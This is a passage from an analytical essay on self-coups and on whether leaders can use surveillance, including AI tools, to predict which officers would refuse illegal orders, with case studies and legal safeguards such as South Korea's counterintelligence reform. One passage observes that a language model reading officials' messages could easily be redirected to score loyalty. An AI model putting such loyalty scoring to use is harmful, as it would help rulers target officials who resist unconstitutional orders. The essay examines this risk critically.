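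The army therefore changed its position twice in less than two weeks. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1993) argues that dropping Serrano was the second stage of a coup against Guatemala's popular movements. If so, the officers may have wanted to close Congress without caring much who was president. Someone reading the officers' messages in May might have noticed this, but only by asking what they wanted from the self-coup as well as whether they supported it.

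### Saied had officers beside him, while Castillo called afterwards

Saied announced his self-coup on television on 25 July 2021 with senior military and security officials at the table. Any officer watching could see that the leadership had agreed to it. That night, soldiers kept Rached Ghannouchi, the speaker of parliament, out of the parliament building. Saied dismissed the defense minister the next day, which suggests that he dealt with the commanders directly.

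How Saied sounded out the commanders is not public, and there is no sign that he put them under surveillance. He had prepared openly, claiming in April that his command of the armed forces extended to the police. Parliament was an easy target because many Tunisians blamed it for the economic crisis and a deadly wave of covid. Tunisia had never set up the constitutional court required by its 2014 constitution, so no such court could order ministers to stop the president, as Guatemala's had done. Saied belonged to no party and had few loyal legislators to lose. Chin and Wright note in Asia Times that he was still in power more than three years later.

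Castillo, by contrast, seems to have acted before any commander had agreed to support him. On 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, he announced that he was dissolving it. The head of the national police, Raúl Alfaro, testified that Castillo phoned him after the speech and ordered him to close Congress and arrest the attorney general. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police jointly declared that they would not support a breach of the constitution. Congress removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, and police arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy.

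Castillo had also used his appointment powers, though clumsily. In 2021, two former service commanders said that the government had retired them for refusing to promote officers whom the presidential palace favored. Evidently, the army still would not follow him. Before the speech, it was also unclear whether his opponents had the 87 votes they needed to remove him, so he might have survived the vote if he had not attempted the self-coup. After it, he had no chance. He could have learned without AI that the police chief would refuse, by phoning him before the speech.

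### Bolsonaro asked

Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022. That December, he and his defense minister showed the commanders of the army, navy and air force drafts of a decree that would have stopped the transfer of power. The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos Baptista Júnior, later testified that they had refused to take part. According to Baptista Júnior, the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, said his forces were at the president's disposal, but Garnier denied this.

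Baptista Júnior also testified that Freire Gomes, the army commander, had warned Bolsonaro that he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes remembered giving a milder warning that Bolsonaro could face legal consequences. Bolsonaro never signed the decree. Baptista Júnior thought that the self-coup would probably have gone ahead if Freire Gomes had agreed.

Bolsonaro had appointed all three commanders, after replacing the previous ones in 2021, but this did not guarantee their support. Their public conduct was also misleading. In November 2022, while Bolsonaro's supporters were camping outside barracks to demand military intervention, the three signed a statement defending peaceful protest. Many of the campers took it as encouragement, and a program assessing the commanders' loyalty might have misread it in the same way.

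In September 2025, a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The majority found that he had led an armed criminal organization that tried to keep him in power through a coup. Justice Luiz Fux voted to acquit him. Bolsonaro says he discussed only options the constitution allowed.

The majority also found that a "parallel" operation inside Abin, the civilian intelligence agency, had served the same organization. Police say its members used an Israeli-made program called FirstMile to locate the phones of politicians, judges and journalists. The court convicted Alexandre Ramagem, who ran the agency from 2019 to 2022.

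This monitoring had no visible effect on the commanders' refusal. It targeted opponents, not the officers whose help Bolsonaro needed, and the agency had reportedly stopped using FirstMile in 2021. The program also tracked phones' locations, which reveal very little about how their owners would respond to an illegal decree. Prosecutors say officers did track Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes in December 2022, but as part of a plan to seize or kill him.

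In January 2023, Bolsonaro's supporters seized the National Congress after weeks of calling on the military to stop Lula's inauguration, according to the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*. The armed forces did not seize power.

Bolsonaro got a clear answer from the two commanders by asking them, but this also made both of them witnesses against him. If he had learned their answer by secretly reading their messages, they would have had no meeting to describe in court. Secretly predicting officers' loyalty could therefore be useful to a leader even when asking them would be more accurate.

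### What the five leaders knew

| Case | What the leader knew beforehand | How he knew | Who defected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru 1992 | The army chief was part of the plot, and many officers resented Congress | Appointments and forced retirements through Montesinos; the role of surveillance is unclear | Legislators and the first vice president, but not the army command | Success; Fujimori ruled until 2000 |
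| Guatemala 1993 | The army would support him at first | Probably direct contact with officers | The Constitutional Court, then the army | Serrano fell in about a week |
| Tunisia 2021 | Senior officers would appear beside him | Probably direct contact with officers | The speaker and several parties, but not the commanders | Success; Saied won re-election in 2024 |
| Peru 2022 | Apparently very little | He gave orders after the announcement | Ministers, police, armed forces and most of Congress | Castillo fell within hours |
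| Brazil 2022 | The army and air force commanders would refuse | He asked them | The army and air force commanders | No decree; Bolsonaro went to prison |

These cases partly support the claim about foresight. Both leaders who succeeded had the top commanders' support before they acted, Castillo apparently did not check whether he had it, and Bolsonaro held back once he learned that he lacked the army's support. However, Serrano also had the army's support at the start, but he failed to foresee how the officers would respond to a court ruling, protests and the threat of sanctions.

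None of the five is known to have relied on secret monitoring to learn which commanders would follow him. This is weaker evidence against the role of surveillance than it seems, because successful surveillance tends to stay secret, particularly while the leader remains in power. Much of what is publicly known about Montesinos came out only after Fujimori's government collapsed in 2000.

### Why a high success rate says little about foresight

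Most self-coups succeed, but leaders choose when to try, so the recorded attempts are not a fair sample of the occasions when they might have tried. The success rate therefore may not show that leaders are good at predicting who will follow them.

Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, makes the same point about ordinary coups. There were 491 attempts between 1950 and 2023, equal to only about 4% of country-years. Zhu concludes that plotters assess their chances carefully and act only when they think the odds are better than even. But if plotters judged their chances correctly and always waited for such odds, clearly more than half of them should succeed, because some would have odds far above even. The success rate was 49.9%, which suggests that many were overconfident or willing to accept worse odds.

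For self-coups, good forecasting is only one possible explanation of a high success rate. Suppose that 100 presidents consider a self-coup, 50 of them try it and 40 succeed. At least three different situations could produce this result:

- **Good forecasts.** Half of the 100 would succeed if they tried. Each president has a forecast that is right 80% of the time and acts only if it is favorable.
- **Strong office.** Eighty of the 100 would succeed, because subordinates usually obey a president. The presidents know nothing about individual loyalties, and half of them try for unrelated reasons, such as a scandal.
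- **Easy targets.** Fifty presidents face a weak, unpopular parliament and would succeed 80% of the time. The other 50 face a strong one and would succeed 20% of the time. Everyone can see which parliaments are weak, and only the presidents facing them try.

| Explanation | Attempts | Successes | Dropped plans | Dropped plans that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecasts | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
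| Strong office | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Easy targets | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

A dataset of attempts contains only the first two columns, which are identical in all three situations. Data on dropped plans could distinguish strong office from the other two explanations, because a president with a strong office who holds back usually gives up a self-coup that would have worked. To distinguish good forecasts from easy targets, the data would also have to record why each president held back. For example, a president who stops because his army commander has privately refused is using information about loyalty, while one who stops because parliament is popular is using public information.

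There is some evidence that the power of the office matters. Zhu finds that leaders are significantly more likely to try to overstay their terms in presidential democracies and in regimes dominated by one person, where power is already concentrated. But this finding is about attempts rather than successes, and a leader with more power over appointments may also know more about the people he has appointed.

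### What dropped plans could add

Brazil is one of the few cases in which outsiders can see that a leader proposed a self-coup, heard the responses and stopped. A definition that requires an overt illegal act might exclude the case, although Brazil's Supreme Court treated it as a completed crime. Other abandoned plans have left partial records. In December 2020, Trump's allies drafted an order for the American military to seize voting machines, but he never signed it.

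A useful record of abandoned self-coup plans would show whom the leader consulted, what they said, what he already believed and what made him stop. It would also show how often a forecast changed a leader's mind. Knowledge of loyalty would look much more important than it does now if most leaders dropped their plans because particular officers were unreliable, and less important if they mostly stopped because of courts, crowds or foreign sanctions.

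Even good records could not establish how many dropped plans would have worked, since nobody gave the orders. Researchers could estimate this from what officers later said they would have done, but officers have a strong incentive to say that they would have defended the constitution. The cases that become public would also be unrepresentative. Brazilian investigators could question the commanders because Bolsonaro had lost power, but a president who drops a plan and stays in office may leave no public trace of it.

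### Surveillance and survival across many countries

The closest cross-national evidence concerns coups against leaders. In *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, a doctoral thesis, Choulis (2021) compared autocracies with and without a secret police between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts occurred in 6.1% of the country-years. Autocracies with a secret police had a lower yearly risk of an attempt, by 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points depending on the model. The 2.7-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 4.8 points.

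The difference is large relative to an average risk of 6.1%. Choulis attributes it to informers and intercepted messages, which expose conspiracies before the plotters are ready, and to officers' fear of arrest. In Bulgaria in 1965, for example, the secret police intercepted plotters' communications and arrested them before they could act. But detecting a plot is different from predicting who will stay loyal. Choulis also cites an estimate that one serviceman in three informed for the KGB in some branches of the Soviet military, yet the plotters of August 1991 could not be sure of their soldiers.

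The study only records whether a secret police existed, not how large it was or how closely it watched officers. It is also hard to tell whether the secret police caused the lower risk. In *Guardians of the Regime*, Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues (2025) examined 31 cases in which autocracies formed a secret police and found that rulers needed money and considerable personal power first. Such rulers may already have been safer from coups. Choulis controls for wealth and military spending, but his main models do not include the ruler's personal power. He could also be underestimating the effect, because Mehrl and colleagues found that rulers were more likely to form a secret police after successful coups in neighboring countries, when they had more reason to fear one at home.

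The results for digital surveillance are weaker. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, when 41 regimes collapsed. They built an index from expert ratings of six practices, including internet shutdowns, filtering, and the censorship and monitoring of social media. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation, was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7%. If that gap lasted ten years, the chance of collapse over the decade would fall from about 31% to 22%.

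That estimate compares different regimes with each other. When Frantz and colleagues tested whether a given regime became safer as it increased digital repression, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The comparison between regimes was also not statistically significant under two other standard methods. More repressive regimes may have been more stable to begin with.

The evidence on protest is firmer. In years when the same regime used more digital repression, protest was 4 to 6 percentage points less likely, from an average probability of 58%. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl 2024) likewise found fewer protests in dictatorships with a secret police. Fewer protests could help a leader during a self-coup. But the digital repression index does not measure whether governments monitor their own officers, and neither study tests whether surveillance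 reduces elite defection.

Rulers also seem to learn a great deal from coup attempts that surveillance failed to prevent. Using data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, Timoneda finds that dictators rapidly concentrate power after failed coups, and argues that they do so partly because a failed coup reveals information to them. Dictators would learn less from a failed coup if their intelligence services had already identified the disloyal.

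No published study appears to test whether leaders with better domestic intelligence succeed more often at self-coups, and such a test would be difficult with so few cases. Suppose 37 of the 46 attempts in Chin and Wright's data succeeded, and researchers could divide the leaders evenly into those with strong intelligence services and those with weak ones. If 21 of the 23 leaders with strong services succeeded and only 16 of the 23 with weak ones did, the success rates would be 91% and 70%. A gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 13% of the time if intelligence made no difference.

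## What governments now do to monitor the loyalty of their own officials

Fujimori and Serrano had no software that could scan the messages of an entire officer corps. Governments can get such software today, but the public record from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows them monitoring officials for things other than loyalty. The US government openly monitors millions of employees for signs of crime and security risks. There are fewer reports that its agencies have looked for political opinions or personal loyalty. Those reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and officials have denied some of them.

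### Security vetting in the United States

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people who hold or apply for American security clearances. Its acting director told Congress that the agency's vetting services support more than four million federal personnel (Overbaugh, 2026, *An Update on DoD's Struggling Background Check System*).

The agency used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, but now it checks criminal, financial and public records automatically and continuously. In Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*, an official explained that if police arrest someone on a Friday, an analyst sees an alert on Monday. The agency says it now learns of possible problems among people with secret clearances about seven years sooner than before. These checks rely on existing records,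 so they can detect an arrest but not whether an official will refuse an order in the future.

Overbaugh said the agency would extend continuous vetting to employees outside national security whose misconduct could still do damage. He also said the agency had failed at its core mission and would not finish its new system until the end of 2028. These problems would not necessarily stop a president from screening his generals, since a small team could read the files of 200 people without such a system.

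AI already does some of the vetting. In June 2026, a DCSA official said the agency was trying to have AI make very small decisions and then give a senior analyst a package of evidence, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. He did not name the systems.

The agency is also building a central tool to spot insider threats across the Defense Department. The head of its insider-threat center said in August 2025 that the tool would match personnel data to two existing checklists, one for the risk of workplace violence and one for the risk of terrorist radicalization, MeriTalk reported. AI would help sort the warning signs, and a human analyst would assess them. There is no particular reason to expect a colonel who would refuse to close Congress to score highly on either checklist.

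### The Pentagon's polygraph project

A separate DCSA project, called Modernizing Polygraph, comes closer to judging what people privately think. As of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools that would analyze text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements described by Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*

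On 30 September, after Sternstein asked about critics' concerns, DCSA said the project's active research did not use generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out coding facial expressions, looking for fleeting "micro-expressions" and analyzing voices. The agency said it would keep monitoring such methods in case they became useful.

DCSA's statement did not address another kind of AI described in the slides, one that researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language. Such a program need not be a large language model, so the statement does not settle whether that work continues. The statement is firm evidence of what the project excluded in September, but much weaker evidence of what the Pentagon will do next.

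Sternstein's list of exclusions does not include eye movements. DCSA has confirmed that it evaluated commercial eye-tracking systems for judging credibility, as Congress required. One of them, EyeDetect, produces a score from tiny changes in the pupils and gaze while someone answers questions on a screen. Biometric Update found in budget documents that tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency gave mixed results, and that officials then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a government-owned algorithm for the same purpose.

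Biometric Update argues that this eye-tracking research is converging with the continuous vetting system. Its evidence is that most of the project's money moved into the budget for the insider-threat platform, and that a DCSA official said vetting would eventually use a "biometric-based data source". But the official was talking about criminal records, which police commonly match by fingerprint, so she may not have meant eye movements. The 2026 budget lists no new money for the eye-tracking research.

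Even if the project succeeded completely, its findings would depend on the questions examiners asked. The same equipment can test whether someone has met a foreign spy or whether he has criticized his boss. To learn whether a general would help close Congress, an examiner would have to ask him something close to that, and the general would then know that someone was considering it.

### Leak hunts and questions about the director

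In 2025, several American agencies began using polygraphs to look for people who had talked to the press. A Pentagon memo in March announced a leak inquiry that could include polygraphs, and the Department of Homeland Security promised more tests, according to NewsNation's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*. In April the FBI confirmed that it was using them too, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025).

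Some FBI polygraph examiners went beyond questions about leaks and at times asked staff whether they had disparaged the bureau's director, Kash Patel, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *The FBI Is Using Polygraphs to Test Officials’ Loyalty* (2025). This is the plainest reported case of an American agency testing personal loyalty, and it seems to have required no technology newer than the polygraph.

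In October 2025, The Washington Post obtained draft Pentagon documents proposing random polygraphs for staff in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff. The story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025), counted more than 5,000 staff in those offices. The drafts set no limit on rank, so they could have covered four-star generals. They were unsigned, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon adopted the plan. A Pentagon spokesperson called accounts of it inaccurate, according to GreaterGood's *Generals Face Random Polygraphs As Pentagon Secrecy Rules Tighten*, though that is a weak source.

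Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, told the Post that the proposal seemed aimed more at ensuring loyalty to the department's leaders than at catching foreign spies. A former senior defense official saw some merit in it but thought its main purpose was to frighten people. Earlier in 2025, one of the defense secretary's advisers complained to the White House that he might have to take such a test, and the White House temporarily stopped the tests.

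Random testing on that scale would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 25 of 5,000 people had leaked, and the polygraph correctly classified 85% of leakers and 85% of everyone else. It would flag about 21 leakers and 746 innocent people. Whoever decided which of them to investigate first could choose those whose politics he disliked.

The Pentagon reportedly gave polygraph tests to some of its most senior officers in 2026 while searching for whoever had leaked information about American weapons stockpiles. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* attributes this to officials briefed on the matter. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not take a test, according to The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026). Neither outlet describes questions about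 politics.

Hunting for leakers has some bearing on self-coups, because warning outsiders is a form of defection. An officer who fears a polygraph may hesitate to tell a legislator about a suspicious order. The tests would have the same effect even if the Pentagon cared only about leaks of stockpile figures, so the effect is not evidence of why officials ordered them.

### Reports that AI looked for hostility to Trump

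In April 2025, Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to monitor staff. Two sources said the software would look for language hostile to Trump or Musk in tools such as Microsoft Teams, and a third had heard the same. Reuters could not confirm that anyone was running such a system. KSL carried the story under the headline *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*.

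The EPA said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. Reader Supported News' *Federal Workers Fear Musk’s ‘Efficiency’ Agency Is Using AI to Spy* quotes another statement, in which the agency denied monitoring or transcribing calls, meetings and calendar entries. Neither statement covers whether anyone used AI to read written messages, including chats.

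The evidence that staff were warned is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were monitored. One manager reportedly told employees, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." People who hear that will write more cautiously whether or not the monitoring software exists.

PEER, which represents public employees in environmental agencies, asked the EPA for keyword lists and any reports on anti-Trump sentiment. Its request also covered any scores for employees' "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment", The National Law Review noted, though nothing public shows that such scores exist. Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration, sent dozens of similar requests to more than ten agencies and said it was still waiting for a meaningful response. It also lists reports that the State Department installed software that records keystrokes and that Veterans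 Affairs officials warned staff about secret recordings of meetings.

In July 2025 the EPA put 139 employees on leave after they signed a letter criticizing its leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Puts 139 Employees on Leave Who Criticized Leadership* (2025). The agency did not need AI to find its most outspoken critics, because they had signed their names. The claim about surveillance assumes that likely refusers hide their opinions. These employees did not, though their colleagues now have more reason to do so.

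In July 2025, The Washington Post reported that a team created by Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had sought emails and chat logs from several spy agencies. The team planned to use AI to search them for people working against Trump's agenda, according to Marcus in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*. Gabbard's press secretary replied that her office was exposing the politicization of intelligence. Lawmakers asked for an investigation, and a letter released by the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025) warned of political screening of career staff.

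The story describes requests and plans, but it does not establish that the team received the messages or that AI ever sorted them. Gabbard's office says in ODNI's *Transparency* that it revoked the clearances of more than 100 intelligence officials over improper communications. The revocations followed the leak of sexually explicit chats on an internal network in early 2025, so they are not evidence of loyalty screening.

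In May 2026, Gabbard's office said it was investigating a CIA officer's allegation that the CIA had spied on her team, according to NTD's *ODNI Says It’s Investigating Allegations CIA Spied on Gabbard Task Force* (2026). If the allegation is true, a president who sets up a small unit to read officials' messages cannot count on hiding its work from agencies that are better at spying.

### China's party members and officers

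The Chinese Communist Party is open about wanting loyalty. It has about 100 million members, and the armed forces answer to it. Its leaders know about preference falsification and often denounce "two-faced" officials, who profess loyalty they do not feel. The party's disciplinary rules, revised in December 2023, let it punish members for privately reading material with serious political problems.

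Most of the documented digital monitoring of Chinese Communist Party members tracks participation or detects corruption. Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app launched in 2019, awards points for reading about the ideas of Xi Jinping, the party's leader, and for answering quizzes. Some employers set point targets, and users soon found software that collected the points for them. Party discipline inspectors compare databases, for example to find officials whose relatives receive money meant for the poor.

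In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on Zero Trust, an AI system for monitoring officials. It had flagged 8,721 officials for misconduct since 2012 in trials covering 30 counties and cities. Some of those places had already stopped using it, apparently because it made officials uncomfortable, and the officials it monitored could turn it off.

The best-known claim to measure loyalty itself came from the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center on 1 July 2022, the anniversary of the party's founding. The research institute announced equipment that would read party members' facial expressions and brain waves while they studied political material. It said the results would show how well they had absorbed their "thought education" and help strengthen their determination to follow the party. The institute had invited 43 of its own party members to try the equipment. It soon deleted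 the announcement after people mocked and criticized it online.

The institute published no accuracy figures, and there is no public evidence that the party or the army adopted the equipment. The institute said the equipment measured how someone responded to a lesson, so a bored loyalist might score worse than an attentive skeptic.

Less is known about how the Chinese army monitors its officers. It has political commissars, party committees and its own discipline inspectors, but no reliable public account describes an AI system that scores officers' loyalty. The recent purges, which included two generals Xi Jinping had promoted, suggest that whatever methods he uses did not let him choose reliable ones. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of another vice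 chairman, Zhang Youxia, whom the army's newspaper accused of undermining Xi's authority.

Monitoring may eventually have caught two disloyal generals, or Xi may have removed them for corruption or for having too much influence, and the talk of disloyalty came afterward. Outsiders cannot check the evidence. Either way, Xi had no free press or independent courts to restrain him, and he still misjudged men he had known for years or changed his mind about them.

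### Spyware and opposition politicians

Opposition politicians are largely out of reach of workplace monitoring, and some elected governments have turned to hacking or wiretaps.

Krzysztof Brejza ran the main Polish opposition alliance's campaign for the 2019 parliamentary election. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used Pegasus, Israeli spyware sold to governments, to hack his phone 33 times that year, mostly during the campaign. Amnesty International independently confirmed the hacking. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages taken from the phone.

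Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's ruling party, admitted in 2022 that the state had bought Pegasus spyware but denied that it had used the program against the opposition. After his party lost power, the new justice minister told parliament that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total includes criminal suspects, so it does not show how many targets were political.

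The Greek case is more relevant to military loyalty. In 2021 Nikos Androulakis, who was about to become leader of the opposition party PASOK, received a link that would have installed the spyware Predator. Greece's intelligence service was also tapping his phone around that time. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis, who had put the service under his own office in 2019, called the tap legal but wrong and said he had not known about it. The government denies using Predator, and in 2024 a supreme court prosecutor cleared state agencies of involvement with it.

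In January 2023 the opposition leader Alexis Tsipras told parliament that Greece's communications privacy authority had confirmed that the intelligence service wiretapped a serving minister and General Konstantinos Floros, the head of the armed forces. The government cited national security and did not explain the individual cases. The case shows that a spy service answering to a democratic leader can listen to the country's top general with ordinary wiretaps, though nothing indicates that anyone was planning a self-coup or trying to predict what Floros would do.

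### How far vetting is from forecasting

| Who is watched | Status of the evidence | What is measured | Who receives the result | Is AI used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal personnel under continuous vetting | Confirmed | Crime, debts and other security risks | Security analysts | Yes, for small decisions |
| US defense personnel, for insider threats | Confirmed, in development | Signs of violence or radicalization | Security analysts | Yes |
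| People who take US defense polygraphs | Research confirmed | Deception | Not public | Several methods ruled out, one not addressed |
| Senior US officers, 2026 | Reported | Leaks | Not public | None reported |
| FBI staff | Reported | Leaks, and at times loyalty to Patel | Not public | None reported |
| EPA staff | Reported, partly denied | Hostility to Trump or Musk | Not public | Reported |
| US intelligence staff | Reported as a plan | Opposition to Trump's agenda | Gabbard's team | Reported as a plan |
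| Party members in Hefei | Claimed by the institute | Response to political lessons | Not public | Claimed |
| Polish opposition politicians | Hacking confirmed | Private messages | Not public, but some reached state television | None reported |
| Greek politicians and officers | Wiretaps confirmed | Phone calls | The intelligence service | None reported |

The type of monitoring with the best evidence is the least like predicting loyalty. No method in the table is known to estimate who would refuse an illegal order.

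Arrests and debts might help a government find officials whom a foreign spy could bribe, but they reveal little about respect for the constitution. Officials' emails, legal objections and past responses to doubtful orders would be more useful for estimating who would support a self-coup, and in the executive branch most of that material is already on government computers. A government could switch a language model with access to it from looking for leaks to rating loyalty by changing a sentence or two of its instructions. The model would score every officer, but without records of past refusals nobody would know whether the scores had any predictive value.

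A forecast for a self-coup would also have to go to a few trusted people around the president. Vetting alerts currently go to security analysts, who work under published standards and have no obvious reason to tell a president which brigade commander might refuse to take part. The reported plan for the intelligence agencies is much closer to such a forecast in this respect than continuous vetting is, because a political appointee's own team would have held the messages.

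The American standards for security clearances include allegiance to the United States rather than to the president. One warning sign is sympathy with people who use illegal means to stop others from exercising their constitutional rights. Read literally, the standards make an officer who would help close Congress a greater security risk than one who would refuse.

According to Biometric Update, those standards do not authorize eye-movement scores or algorithmic judgments of deception as evidence, and the intelligence director would probably have to issue a new directive to allow them. She could do that without Congress. Courts rarely question decisions about clearances, and an officer without a clearance cannot hold most sensitive commands.

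Removing other limits would require legislation. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement. Senator Slotkin (2026) reads the National Security Act as barring intelligence agencies from targeting protected speech. She was writing about domestic organizations, so it is less certain how far her reading would protect the agencies' own staff.

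Military officers have less protection than civilians. Under Article 88 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a commissioned officer who uses contemptuous words about the president or Congress commits a crime. Prosecutors do not ordinarily charge officers over purely private conversations. But without any change in the law, a defense secretary could cite the article as a reason to search official messages for insults to the president, and the search would produce a list of officers who dislike the president.

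## What each view implies for preventing a self-coup

A legislature could ban searching officers' messages for insults to the president. How much that would help prevent a self-coup depends on why self-coups succeed. If presidents win because they know who will refuse orders, keeping that knowledge from them makes sense. If soldiers obey because they expect everyone else to obey, changing those expectations would do more than the ban. People who think presidents succeed because of the powers of their office, or soon will because of obedient machines, have reason to limit both the powers and the machines. If surveillance mostly misleads rulers, publicizing its mistakes may help.

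### Keeping officers' politics from the president

South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command allegedly kept files on generals' politics before the failed martial law of 2024. In January 2026, an advisory panel told the defense minister to dissolve the command and end its background checks across the military. The panel would have allowed only basic data collection on generals, under the ministry's inspector general, according to Hwang (2026), in *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years*.

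Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back announced the final plan in June. The ministry would divide up the counterintelligence command's work and stop compiling intelligence on military personnel (Bahk 2026, *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command*). It would also abolish "reputation" reports, which record what other people say about an officer (Lee Jong-yoon 2026, *Ahn Gyu-back: "You Can't Carve Rotten Wood"*).

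The command closed on 31 July. NewsTomato's *460 Counterintelligence Staff Return to Their Units* (2026) reports that, of its roughly 3,000 staff, about 460 officers and sergeants returned to their original services and 600 conscripts will leave as their service ends. The rest joined three bodies, whose duties Bahk (2026) describes in *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters*.

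| Body | Main work | Staff from the old command |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters | Foreign spies, terrorism, defense technology, cybersecurity | About 1,500 |
| Defense Security Support Group | Security inspections of large units, security incidents | About 200 |
| Defense Investigation Headquarters | Espionage, leaks of military secrets and similar crimes | About 200 |

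South Korea's government wanted to separate intelligence, oversight and investigation, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Republic of Korea Has Completed the Reorganization of Its Military Counterintelligence* (2026). Under martial law, the investigators would now run joint investigations, so a counterintelligence chief who had compiled a list of enemies would need another agency's help to pursue them. Lee Jong-yoon reports that the plan also included an outside inspector for the new headquarters, a mostly civilian compliance committee, and regular reports to parliament. The ministry also plans a law to punish counterintelligence staff for illegal activities.

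Until such a law passes, a later president could undo much of the reform. The government created the new headquarters by presidential decree, and Yoon's government undid the 2018 reform within four years. Hwang notes that a ruling-party legislator told reporters the command had revived 12 of 47 abolished functions. The newspaper Metro reports complaints that governments shake up military intelligence whenever power changes hands.

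It is also unclear whether the collection has stopped. In October 2026, Seoul Shinmun reported that the Counterintelligence Headquarters and the Security Support Group could still gather reputation reports, under vague rules. Agents risk breaking the law if they collect these reports and neglecting their duty if they don't. Files on the activities of 590,000 reservists still exist.

A president can also get political information from other agencies. In August 2026, a ruling-party legislator alleged that the civilian intelligence service had tracked more than 30 people during Yoon's presidency, including politicians and religious figures. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Geonyoung* says the unit responsible was called a task force against North Korean influence operations and sent 16 weekly reports to Kim Tae-hyo, one of Yoon's security advisers.

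In the United States, agencies can buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, the privacy group EPIC supports two bills that would close this loophole. The bills would protect officers along with everyone else, but they would not stop a ministry from reading emails on its own system.

Nagawa argues that democracies need new legal protections for civil servants, designed for an age of merged data. Older protections mostly govern hiring, discipline and dismissal, so they apply once a ministry acts against an official, when it may already have worked out who would resist. Nagawa's argument therefore suggests limits that apply earlier. For example, a law could stop ministries from combining email and personnel records to rate officials' loyalty, and let officials see any score that affected their careers. Such a law would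 be hard to enforce, because a prosecutor promoted to a distant post may never suspect that a score was involved.

### Making refusal easy to expect

Germany's Soldiers Act forbids soldiers to carry out an order that would involve committing a crime, and allows them to refuse one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. If a soldier refuses an order because he wrongly believes he may, the law excuses him when he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to challenge the order through legal channels first.

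Teaching everyone the same rule also changes what soldiers expect of each other. In the earlier example, fear of surveillance had raised the ten commanders' thresholds, which then ran from 1 to 10, so nobody would refuse first. If legal protection lowered each threshold by one, the first commander would refuse alone and the other nine would follow.

A general duty to refuse unlawful orders helps little if soldiers do not recognize them. Some of the troops who arrived at South Korea's parliament in 2024 thought they were responding to North Korea. A more specific rule could help. In July 2025, the National Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to forbid anyone from obstructing legislators entering the Assembly and to bar soldiers and police from entering without the speaker's permission, so a police officer at the gate no longer has to decide whether martial law itself is valid.

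Officers who refuse unlawful orders also need quick protection. Colonel Yoo Jae-won, who stalled that night, waited until September 2026 for a court to cancel his suspension. Officers who followed his case could reasonably conclude that refusing such an order might damage their careers for almost two years, even if a court sided with them.

Public reminders of the duty to refuse illegal orders can provoke the president. In November 2025, six Democratic members of the US Congress released a video telling service members that they could refuse such orders. The video restated existing law, but it also let soldiers know that many others had heard the same message. Trump called it seditious, and the Pentagon began investigating one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. That response may have taught some officers that even discussing refusal is risky.

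Legislators can also give soldiers a shared reason to refuse, provided they can meet. South Korea's Assembly could vote only because enough members got into the building. Remote voting, which Brazil's Senate first used in March 2020 during the pandemic, would make it harder to stop a vote by closing the building. A president could still cut communications or dispute the result, so legislators would need to agree beforehand on the procedure and a backup meeting place. None of this helps if the president's party controls parliament and approves of the self-coup.

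Soldiers taught to question orders might also refuse lawful ones from a president they dislike. Giving them a short list of prohibited acts, such as detaining legislators to stop a vote, carries less of this risk than inviting them to judge the president's motives.
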